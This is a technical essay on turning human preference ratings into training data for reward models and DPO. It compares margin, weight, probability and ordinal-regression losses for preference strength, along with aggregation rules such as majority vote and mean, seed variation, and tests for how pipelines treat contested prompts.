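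To limit how much dissent they attribute to error, developers can mix in comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct sum against a wrong one. If raters get 3% of these wrong, that supports a flip rate of about 0.03, and a developer who sets it at 0.2 needs another reason for doing so. The true rate may be higher on difficult prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so it's worth including some hard questions with checkable answers too. Disagreement between raters is a poor substitute for this measurement because it also includes differences in what they want.

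## Using how strongly a rater preferred a response

Smoothing and vote shares use only which response each rater chose. Many rating forms also record how much better the rater thought that response was, but most developers discard this information.

Reducing a seven-point answer, from −3 to +3, to a binary label gives +1 ("slightly better") and +3 ("much better") the same label and leaves 0 without one. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang and colleagues, reproduces Nvidia's instructions to raters, which include an example of each level. In the "slightly better" example, two correct explanations of photosynthesis differ mainly in style and formatting. In the "much better" example, a user wants a list with lower-case markers starting from "d", and the worse response uses capitals and gets the facts about respiration wrong.

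The instructions also determine what strength means. Nvidia's raters may choose "slightly better", the level for minor differences and matters of taste, only if both responses are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well. If the responses are tied in every other way, raters should prefer the shorter one, so some slight preferences reflect only length. Raters choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. A rater who intensely dislikes the tone of a correct response is supposed to record only a slight preference, so a −3 in this dataset usually reflects a serious fault in a response rather than how strongly the rater felt.

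### Why separate scores convert badly

Some datasets contain only a score for each response, with no comparisons. A developer can subtract one score from the other to estimate how strongly the rater preferred a response, but rounding alone makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose a rater thinks two responses deserve 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale but can only give whole numbers. The responses get 3 and 4, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 1. Two responses that deserve 2.6 and 3.4 both get 3, which hides a difference of 0.8. Two excellent responses can also both get the top score even if one is better.

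Nvidia's raters scored each response for helpfulness and also compared responses in pairs, so Wang and colleagues could test both kinds of data. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the recorded preference, but preferences derived from the scores made worse training data. After DPO on the direct comparisons, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a GPT-4 model. After DPO on the derived preferences, it scored 32.6%, below the 38.1% it scored before DPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that raters apply different standards when they score responses one at a time.

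A similar test on reward models found a smaller difference, 93.7% against 92.9% on RewardBench. But both models had already been trained on the helpfulness scores, so the converted scores gave them little new information.

### Four ways to use the strength

Let $k$ be the strength of a preference for B, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Developers have used $k$ to set the margin, the weight or the target in the loss. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, uses a different loss.

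| Method | Loss for a preference of strength $k$ for B | Typical values, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\ln\sigma(d-m_k)$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| Weight | $-w_k\ln\sigma(d)$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| Probability | $-q_k\ln\sigma(d)-(1-q_k)\ln(1-\sigma(d))$ | 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Ordinal regression | $-\ln\bigl[\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d)\bigr]$ | learned from the data |

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the margin to Llama 2, for which Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference strength. The paper credits Apple with turning the levels into probabilities. The weight comes from Wang and colleagues.

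For Llama 3, Meta kept only the comparisons with a clear preference. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta also treated the top two of its four levels of preference strength alike, which left no differences on which to base a graded margin.

Ordinal regression, which Afsharrad and colleagues propose, assumes that a rater perceives the reward gap plus random noise and chooses a grade based on where this noisy gap falls. Thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ and their mirror images on the negative side divide the line into seven segments, one for each grade, with a tie in the middle. With a tie and only one level of preference on each side, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper model.

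The top level has no upper threshold, so its loss is $-\ln\sigma(d-\zeta_3)$, which is the margin loss with a learned margin. The lower levels have an upper threshold, so a "slightly better" label also pushes the gap $d$ down when it is too large. If the thresholds for that label are 0.5 and 1.5, the best gap is 1. Under the margin and weight losses, the loss for a single slight preference keeps falling as the gap grows.

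### What the choice does to a split vote

Suppose three raters prefer B and one prefers A. Without a margin, the best gap is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Now give every label a margin of 1, which changes sign for the rater who prefers A. The slope of the combined loss is zero when

$$3\,\sigma(1-d) = \sigma(1+d).$$

Substituting $x = e^d$ gives $x^2 - 2ex - 3 = 0$, so $x = 5.94$ and the gap is 1.78. The reward model would predict that 86% of people prefer B, although only 75% of the raters did. A margin that is the same for every rater adds no information about how strongly raters preferred a response, but it inflates the predicted majority.

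The methods differ much more on the running example, in which three raters slightly prefer B, one sees no difference, and one strongly prefers A. This table leaves out the tie and uses invented thresholds for ordinal regression.

| Method | Values used | Reward gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | none | 1.10 |
| Margin | 1 for slight, 3 for strong | 1.71 |
| Weight | 1 for slight, 3 for strong | 0 |
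| Probability | 0.75 for slight, 0.95 for strong | 0.30 |
| Ordinal regression | thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.31 |

Weighting turns the vote into 3 against 3, so one strong objection cancels three mild preferences. A larger margin barely increases the objection's effect, because the slope of the loss for one label can never exceed 1 in size and the objector's label is already close to that limit with a margin of 1. Raising that margin to 3 lowers B's lead only from 1.78 to 1.71. If a developer adds margins to make strong objections count for more, B ends up further ahead than with binary labels.

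The choice of weights matters as much as the method. Nvidia's weights of 1, 2 and 3 are just the numbers on its form. If a developer used 1, 3 and 10 instead, the same raters would count as 3 against 10, and A would lead by 1.20. The raters' answers don't show whether "much better" should count as much as three slight preferences or ten.

Papers also differ on which probability to assign to each rating. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, but they used 80% in their own experiments, which raises the gap from 1.10 to 1.39. They gave the next level, "better", a target of 1, which no finite gap can produce. Afsharrad and colleagues give an example in which "better" gets 0.85.

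If strength represents how reliable a label is, a developer can measure the probabilities by asking raters to judge the same comparisons again. Under the same crude assumptions as before, the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that participants pick their favoured response with a probability of about 0.71 when the preference is slight and 0.85 when it is strong. The samples are too small to adopt these figures, but a developer can repeat the measurement with a few hundred comparisons. Repeated judgments cannot determine the weights if strength instead represents how much a preference should count.

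### Do raters mean the same thing by "much better"?

All four methods assume that a +3 from one rater means the same as a +3 from another, but some raters use the ends of the scale freely and others almost never do. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which people who agreed on the better response still gave inconsistent scores. Ordinal regression doesn't solve this, because it learns one set of thresholds for all raters.

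One remedy is to divide each rater's grades by that rater's typical grade size. Suppose the objector in the example gives a 3 to every comparison, for one side or the other, while the other raters always give a 1. After division, each of their grades counts as 1, and B leads by three votes to one. If the objector instead almost always gives a 1, the 3 in this comparison keeps most of its extra weight. The same five answers can therefore mean a clear lead for B or nearly a draw, and a developer needs to know who gave each grade to tell which.

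The correction can erase real differences in importance, for example if one rater happened to get comparisons about medical advice and another got comparisons about spelling. Assigning comparisons at random largely prevents this. But some people may care more than others about what a chatbot writes. Dividing by the spread gives them all roughly the same total influence, and whether it should is a question of fairness rather than measurement.

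Liu and colleagues' definition gives every rater the same scale, a percentage of the population. It also asks raters to guess what other people think instead of reporting their own view. The method works if the guesses are right on average, and Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound.

When the guesses are right on average, finer levels make each label less noisy. If 80% of people prefer B, a binary label is 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. A rater with levels at 0, 0.5 and 1 can average 0.8 by answering 1 three times out of five and 0.5 otherwise, which cuts the variance to 0.06. With levels at every quarter, the variance can fall to 0.01. However, the percentage measures how many people agree, not how much the difference matters. Everyone would prefer a response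 with a spelling mistake corrected, so this definition counts that as a very strong preference.

### Nvidia's comparison of the losses

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons with the ordinary loss, with margins of 1 to 3 and with weights of 1 to 3. These are the RewardBench scores, in per cent, for models that had no earlier training on helpfulness scores:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
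|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Weighting raised the overall score by 1.2 points, while the margin didn't raise it at all. Both raised the safety score, the margin by 4.1 points and weighting by 2.7, but the ordinary loss was best at reasoning. The safety tests check whether a model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it. Nvidia's data contain no unsafe content, so the safety gain can't come from raters' strong views on dangerous requests. The gain also nearly disappeared in models that had first learned to predict helpfulness scores, where the three losses reached 93.7, 94.0 and 94.3 on safety. Weighting still had the highest overall score in these models, where the three losses reached 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7.

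Wang and colleagues explain the result by looking at the losses on individual comparisons. If the raters chose "much better" and the model has the right order with a gap of 1, the margin loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. They worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. It can't do this directly, because its slope still pushes the gap in the right direction, but it may use up the model's capacity on comparisons it already ranks correctly. When the model has the order badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the weighted loss is larger (9.15 against 6.00) and its slope is almost three times as steep. They also expect weighting to reduce the effect of raters' mistakes, which are more common when the two responses are close in quality.

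The advantage hardly carried over to language models. With DPO, the ordinary, margin and weighted versions scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%. These differences are well within what chance could produce, though Wang and colleagues call the weighted version the best.

The margin may have had little effect in DPO because of the drift penalty $\beta$, which Nvidia set to 0.001 for the margin version. At that value, reaching a margin of 3 would mean multiplying the odds of the preferred response by $e^{3000}$, so the gap stays close to zero throughout training. When the gap is that small, the margin acts as a mild weight, and a label with a margin of 3 produces a gradient only 1.3 times as large as one with a margin of 1.

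### Learning the thresholds from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues tested ordinal regression with three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench scores, in per cent, for the version that kept the thresholds symmetric, which generally did better than the version that let the two sides differ.

| Data and base model | Margin | Weight | Probability | Ordinal regression |
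|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

A simpler loss did best in three of these six settings. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, a simpler loss did best in only one of six settings, where the margin loss beat every ordinal version for Mistral on HelpSteer3. Ordinal regression therefore has the best record overall, but no loss is reliably better than the others.

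Each result comes from a single training run, and one of the paper's experiments suggests how much runs can vary. Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the training labels up or down one level at random, which never reverses a preference. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels moved, the model scored 84.3, 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 on RewardBench. They conclude that the thresholds compensate for errors in how raters use the scale. Another possibility is that RewardBench scores depend mostly on the direction of each preference and that differences of three or four points are partly luck. If so, many of the differences in the table are too small to be informative.

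The paper also compares ordinal regression with the ordinary loss, which the main tables omit. On RewardBench, ordinal regression reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 433 to 282. It also reduced the average size of an error, meaning how far the worse response outscored the better one, from 3.827 to 0.501.

The drop in the number of errors shows that using preference strength beat ignoring it, but only in one run. The drop in their size is harder to interpret, because dividing all of a model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average error from 3.8 to 0.5 without changing any rankings. The ordinary loss lets scores grow without limit, and Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes over the data, whereas Wang and colleagues found that more than one caused overfitting. Ordinal regression needs a penalty to keep its thresholds small, which also keeps its scores small. A fair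 comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical size of its score gaps.

The method doesn't learn the strength of the penalty from the data. The best strength varied between models and datasets, so the developer has to choose it, and the choice affects the size of the reward gaps used in reinforcement learning.

Afsharrad and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons, ordinal regression predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For reward models trained with the other losses, the researchers fitted thresholds after training, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. About 22% of the combined grades in this dataset are 0 and another 33% are +1 or −1, so always answering "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time.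 Ordinal regression clearly beats that rule, but the other models do worse than the rule, which makes them very weak baselines.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Grades of preference strength are ordinal, so a 3 on the form indicates a stronger preference than a 1, but not necessarily one three times as strong. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers should collect cardinal feedback, in which the numbers also measure how much stronger one preference is than another.

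The argument holds even when raters agree on which answers are better. Suppose one language model gives the better answer to a medical question and another gives the better answer to a question about style. Two developers agree on which answer is better for both questions, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their binary labels are identical, so any training method that uses only such labels, however many there are, must give both developers the same model, and one of them would have preferred the other model.

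How often raters choose one response over another can give some indication of how strongly they prefer it, as in the earlier 60/40 example. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the two faults produce the same votes. Most datasets also have only one vote per comparison, which can't show how often raters would choose each response.

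They therefore asked five raters how much they would pay, from an imaginary budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. The raters reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one comparison, about common data structures, the worse response was a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both responses adequately explained "nuclear family", and the improvement was worth 0.13. The first amount is 49 times the second, but weights from 1 to 3 can differ by at most a factor of three.

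If a rater would pay $w$ for B over A, the loss is $(d-w)^2$, where $d$ is B's score minus A's. With several raters, the best $d$ is the average of their amounts. If three raters would pay 1 for B and one would pay 10 for A, A leads by 1.75. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation so that rich or free-spending raters don't dominate. This again assumes that everyone deserves the same total influence.

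In their most direct test, raters judged pairs of simplified models that differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the model the rater preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on amounts matched the rater's preference in 92% of those. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information that choices lack.

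The evidence from full training is weaker. On held-out comparisons, a Mistral-7B model trained on amounts favoured the better response 51.6% of the time and one trained with DPO 51.1%, both close to guessing. Weighting each comparison by its amount widened the difference, to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on amounts did better where one response was better in substance and worse where the responses differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%), which is the trade-off its designers wanted. It also won 5.9% of its Arena-Hard comparisons, or about 30 of 500, while the DPO model won 3.8%, or about 19.

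### Comparing one preference with another

It is hard to put a number on the strength of a preference, so Chittepu and colleagues use a second comparison instead. A judge sees two preferences, say B over A on one prompt and D over C on another, and decides which is stronger. If the first is stronger, training uses the current reward gap between D and C as the margin for B over A. If that gap is 0.8, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(d-0.8)$, where $d$ is the reward gap between B and A. Each training step treats the margin as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by scoring C above D.

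Two experiments tested this in DPO with Llama-3.2-3B. In one, the stronger preferences were identified from the scores in UltraFeedback. In the other, which used only 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged which were stronger. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each method's responses above those of ordinary DPO.

| Method | Full dataset | 5,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 for every label | 54.9% | 53.1% |
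| Margin equal to the score difference | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Weight equal to the score difference | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Margin learned from comparing preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The learned margins performed best in both experiments, narrowly on the full dataset and by 5 points on the small one. The ranking was the same on AlpacaEval 2.0, although on the small dataset the lead over score-based margins was within the margin of error. Weighting did worse than margins here, the reverse of Nvidia's result with reward models. This conflict is another reason not to treat either loss as standard.

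The outcome also depended on how Chittepu and colleagues paired the preferences. The results above come from random pairs, where strong preferences supply most of the training signal. When they gave every preference equal representation as the stronger of a pair, the model became more accurate on close calls but less accurate on clear ones. It was much better at predicting which response had the higher score (80.0% against 71.1%), but its win rate on the full dataset fell to 57.8%.

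No human rater made any of these judgments, so the claim that people find them easier than grading is untested. Each judgment requires reading two prompts and four responses, which is a lot of work for one binary answer.

A few hundred such judgments could still help check ordinary grades. A developer can show a third person two comparisons, one that a rater graded +3 and one that another rater graded +1, hide the grades, and ask which preference is stronger. If people pick the +3 only about half the time, weighting by strength would mainly give more influence to raters who tend to use the ends of the scale.

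## Testing how far the choices change the trained model

Most of the experiments described so far change one step and measure the result with a benchmark or an AI judge. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied several choices on a single set of human ratings, so readers can compare the size of each choice's effect.

The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, including 5,475 for toxicity. The ratings cover 1,761 responses, with about three raters each. An uncensored model generated the responses so that raters would see offensive ones too.

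Ali and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, with the less toxic response marked as preferred, and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's responses from 0 to 1.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The table shows how much toxicity changed after training, averaged across the seven models. Ali and colleagues don't report how many comparisons each rule produced, so the amounts of data are inferred from the rules' definitions.

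| Rule | Data available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest grade | 1,761 labels | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 labels | −0.158 |
| One random rater | 1,761 labels | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | about 260 labels | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing it.

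The result for the mean counts against this explanation. Averaging also erases disagreement, since grades of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three 3s. Yet switching from majority vote to the mean closes 0.071 of the 0.084-point gap between majority vote and keeping every rating, or about 85%. The remaining 0.013 points could come from preserved disagreement or from the extra data, since keeping every rating also tripled the amount of data.

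Graded scores probably explain more of the gain. The mean uses every rater's grade, so it is a steadier measure of how toxic people find a response than any single grade. Majority vote uses only the most common grade, and with two or three raters and five grades there often isn't one. If two raters differ, or three raters give three different grades, the rule picks one of their grades at random, just as the one-rater rule does, which would explain why the two rules' results are so close. A vote between two responses has fewer possible answers and more often produces a majority, so the 53% advantage may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

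Full consensus did worst, but it also had very little data. Raters disagreed on the grades for 85.3% of the 1,761 responses, which leaves about 260. The number of comparisons may be even smaller, because DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. The study did not train on a random 260 of the averaged labels, which would have shown how much of the shortfall comes from the size of the dataset.

Much of the reduction in toxicity may not depend on the toxicity ratings. Toxicity fell by about 0.146 in models that Ali and colleagues trained only on ratings of emotional awareness, as much as in those trained on one random toxicity rating per response. The seven models started with few safeguards, and perhaps any training that favours considerate responses makes such models more polite.

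Chance is also hard to rule out. The researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the order of the data and other random steps in training). They repeated each condition on seven models, but all seven used the same five datasets. If the random choices in one dataset were lucky, all seven models would benefit, and averaging their results wouldn't reveal it.

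### Scales, rater groups and algorithms

With every rating kept, the five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a binary scale by 0.198. Raters saw only the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues merged its grades afterwards to make the coarser versions. For the binary version they also removed the neutral answers, so part of its smaller reduction may come from having fewer ratings. The experiment measures the effect of merging or dropping grades after collection, and raters given only two options might answer differently.

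The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups:

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are smaller than the one between majority vote and keeping every rating, and harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini scores all the models by one standard. Given the same responses, Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of giving a higher grade for emotional awareness, so the two groups seem to use the term differently. The model trained on White raters' answers came closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness, but Black users might well prefer the other model. Two experts checked the automatic scores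 on 50 responses and agreed with 85% of them, but this doesn't show whose standard to use.

Apart from full consensus, the training algorithm made the largest difference in the study. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, lowered it by only 0.020.

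### What a toxicity score leaves out

A model can become less toxic in ways that users would dislike. One prompt in the study is a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A refusal, a change of subject and a patient correction could all score close to zero for toxicity. The raters also judged helpfulness, but none of the training experiments used those ratings or measured whether the models stayed helpful.

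Ali and colleagues tested general knowledge using 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Qwen3-14B scored 56.9% before training, 59.4% after training on every rating, 53.3% with majority vote and 51.4% with full consensus. The other models didn't show a consistent advantage for keeping every rating, which beat majority vote on four of the seven models and lost on three. For the smallest model, full consensus gave the best score of the five rules.

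### Four complete pipelines on one comparison

A real pipeline combines several of these choices. The next table applies four complete pipelines to the running example, in which five raters scored B against A at +1, +1, +1, 0 and −3. The last column shows how strongly the example pushes a model towards B when the model starts with a reward gap of zero. This value is the negative slope of the loss at that gap, and we can use it to compare the pipelines even where no finite gap minimises the loss.

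| Pipeline | Target for B | Weight | Margin | Best gap | Push towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority:** leave out the tie, take the majority's choice, smooth by 0.1, ignore strength | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| **Closest three:** keep the three closest scores, drop wide spreads and zero averages, use strength as the margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | no finite value | 0.73 |
| **Mean:** average all five scores, drop the comparison if the result is a tie, give every other comparison a weight of 1 | none | 0 | none | no effect | 0 |
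| **Balanced jury:** count the tie as half a vote each, give the dissenter's group half the seats, ignore strength | 0.44 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

The second pipeline joins Nvidia's filter to the kind of margin in Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They train with DPO on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, drop the ties, and by default make the margin proportional to the strength of the preference. (The table assumes a scaling factor of 1.)

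The same five answers can produce a clear preference for B, an unlimited preference for B, no training signal or a slight preference for A. Even the slight preference for A, a gap of −0.25, can matter. If a model starts out writing A and B equally often and the drift penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, the best attainable model writes A about 12 times as often as B.

If all five raters had entered +2, every pipeline would have favoured B, so contested comparisons are where the choice of pipeline matters most.

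The example also shows why testing one choice at a time can mislead. One such choice is a rule that drops any comparison whose combined result is a tie. Adding this rule to the majority pipeline changes nothing here, because three votes to one isn't a tie. Removing it from the mean pipeline restores the comparison with a target of one half and a weight of 1, which pushes the reward gap towards zero. A developer who tested the rule only with majority voting might conclude that it hardly matters.

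### Setting up a sensitivity test

Researchers in other fields have a name for trying out every reasonable way of processing the data. *IPMAN* (2026) traces multiverse analysis to Steegen and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 that researchers repeat an analysis on all the datasets that reasonable processing choices would produce. For preference data, the test could go as follows:

1. Fix the raw answers, the starting model and a list of random seeds. Five seeds would be a reasonable number.
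2. Run each pipeline on the raw answers without training anything. Count how many comparisons disappear, reverse direction or get a different target.
3. Train the baseline pipeline once with each seed. The spread of the results shows how much a model changes when the data processing stays the same.
4. Change one choice, such as the aggregation rule, and train again with the same seeds. Restore it before changing the next one.
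5. Train models with combinations of the changes.
6. Compare the differences between pipelines with the differences between seeds, and do this separately for contested prompts.

The second step takes very little work and may make some of the training unnecessary. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a test in which three other AI judges relabelled 2,400 responses, and the new labels went through the same procedure for building comparisons. The direction of preference stayed the same for 91.7% of the comparisons and reversed for only 1.2%. With so few reversals, the choice of judge can do little to change which responses training favours.

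Different consensus rules can also leave different numbers of training pairs. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) reports these numbers for three rules, where the votes are a model's answers in different languages. For Qwen, taking the most common answer left 8,392 pairs, requiring a strict majority left 5,384, and weighting votes by confidence left 9,712. A developer who compares such rules should also train on random subsets of equal size, as when testing a filter.

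### How much do models differ by chance?

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training with different seeds as the control condition, because it shows how much models differ when the recipe stays the same. In that project, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

Variation between seeds is sometimes larger than the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how much the models' actions depended on their written reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. The averages differ by 0.06, but the first objective's runs span 0.18. With only one run per objective, either one could have scored higher.

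A choice about data can also change results by much more than the random variation between training runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares three filtering thresholds in reinforcement learning for programming, with three seeds each. In models with 32 billion parameters, accuracy varied by less than half a point between seeds, and the thresholds ranked in the same order every time. The rewards came from running code against tests. Human preferences are noisier, so a developer who trains on them can't assume that results will be as consistent between seeds.

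If a pipeline uses a reward model, training that model adds another source of randomness. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. Some of that variance may come from models scoring every response higher or lower by a constant amount, which doesn't affect the ranking, but the test should still use a new reward model for each seed.

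Running many pipelines only once each can make random variation look like a difference in pipeline quality. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run each of six equally good pipelines, the best will score about 5 points higher than the worst on average. Chance may also account for some of the differences between cleaning methods in PrefCleanBench, or between losses on RewardBench.

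Using the same seed for two pipelines doesn't remove this problem. If a filter drops even a few comparisons, the remaining ones fall into different batches, and training takes a different path from the start.

### Testing combinations without training hundreds of models

With five choices and two options for each, changing one at a time takes six conditions, including the baseline. With five seeds per condition, that is 30 training runs. Testing all 32 combinations with five seeds each would take 160 runs.

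A design with fewer runs trains each of the 32 combinations once, with a different seed each time. For example, 16 runs use majority vote and 16 use the mean, so the developer can compare the average scores of the two groups. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the estimated effect of each choice has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 points when changing one choice at a time with nearly the same number of runs. The developer can estimate the variation between seeds by repeating one combination a few times.

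The 32 runs also show whether two choices interact. The developer calculates the effect of dropping tied results under majority vote, then under the mean, and subtracts one from the other. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that researchers often skip this step. They instead fit a regression that adds up an independent effect for each decision, which can't capture interactions like the one in the five-rater example.

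### Training settings can favour one pipeline

Comparing datasets under identical training settings can be unfair, because the best settings depend on the data. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The best settings for one preference dataset did not reliably carry over to another. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

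Soft labels may perform worse than majority labels only because the learning rate was tuned for majority labels. Developers can guard against this by running the test twice, once with the same settings for all pipelines and once after tuning each pipeline with the same budget. If the ranking of the pipelines changes, the settings explain part of the difference.

The loss on held-back comparisons isn't a good guide for this tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with benchmark performance, and at the smallest size the settings with the lowest loss were the worst for chat. The loss also can't be used to compare pipelines with different targets, because its lowest possible value depends on the target. That value is 0 for a target of 1 but 0.56 for a target of 0.75, so soft labels would look worse even if the model learned them perfectly.

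### Measuring contested prompts separately

An average over all test prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose 5% of the prompts are contested requests, and a new aggregation rule raises the share of these requests that the model helps with from 20% to 60%. The model's overall rate of helping rises by only 2 percentage points. If people are evenly split over whether the model should help with the contested requests, their average approval might not change.

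Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found the same masking in evaluation data. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison in MultiPref. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' labels ranked the six language models in the dataset in the same order. Jha estimates that changing the raters would reorder a list of 20 models almost every time, because the models would be closer together. A reward model learns from each comparison rather than from the ranking, so it would be exposed to the reversals even if the ranking stayed the same.

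The measured reversal rate also depended on how Jha labelled a group when two of its raters disagreed. Treating every split as a tie gave a rate of 2.5% over the whole dataset, while resolving splits in favour of A gave 29.8%.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is unlikely to reveal these changes, particularly since reward models can be just as decisive where raters are divided. A developer needs to look at what the model writes. The developer should choose contested prompts from the raters' raw answers, before any filter removes them, and keep those prompts out of training. The developer can then sample perhaps ten responses to each prompt and record how often the model refuses, or how often it mentions something like the Pell Grant. Raters from each side of the original split can judge whether the responses are acceptable to them.

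Drawing several responses matters because Ali and colleagues had the model always continue with its most probable word, which hides gradual changes. Roughly speaking, a model whose chance of refusing rose from 10% to 45% would still help every time, while one that moved from 49% to 51% would appear to have switched from always helping to always refusing.

### A larger experiment on the mix of opinions

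Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied contested questions on a larger scale. They used survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these training sets, using five different sequences of training methods.

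On questions that the training data covered with different wording, all the models exaggerated the imbalance. If one group supplied 70% of the examples, more than 70% of the models' answers agreed with that group. The pattern remained when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the answers, not just the most likely one. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

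The experiment varies the mix of opinions directly and doesn't test aggregation rules or filters, but these also change the mix. In the earlier example, a filter that required three raters to agree raised the majority's share of the labels on refusals from 60% to 77%. If Liu and colleagues' result carries over to such data, training would widen the majority's lead further.

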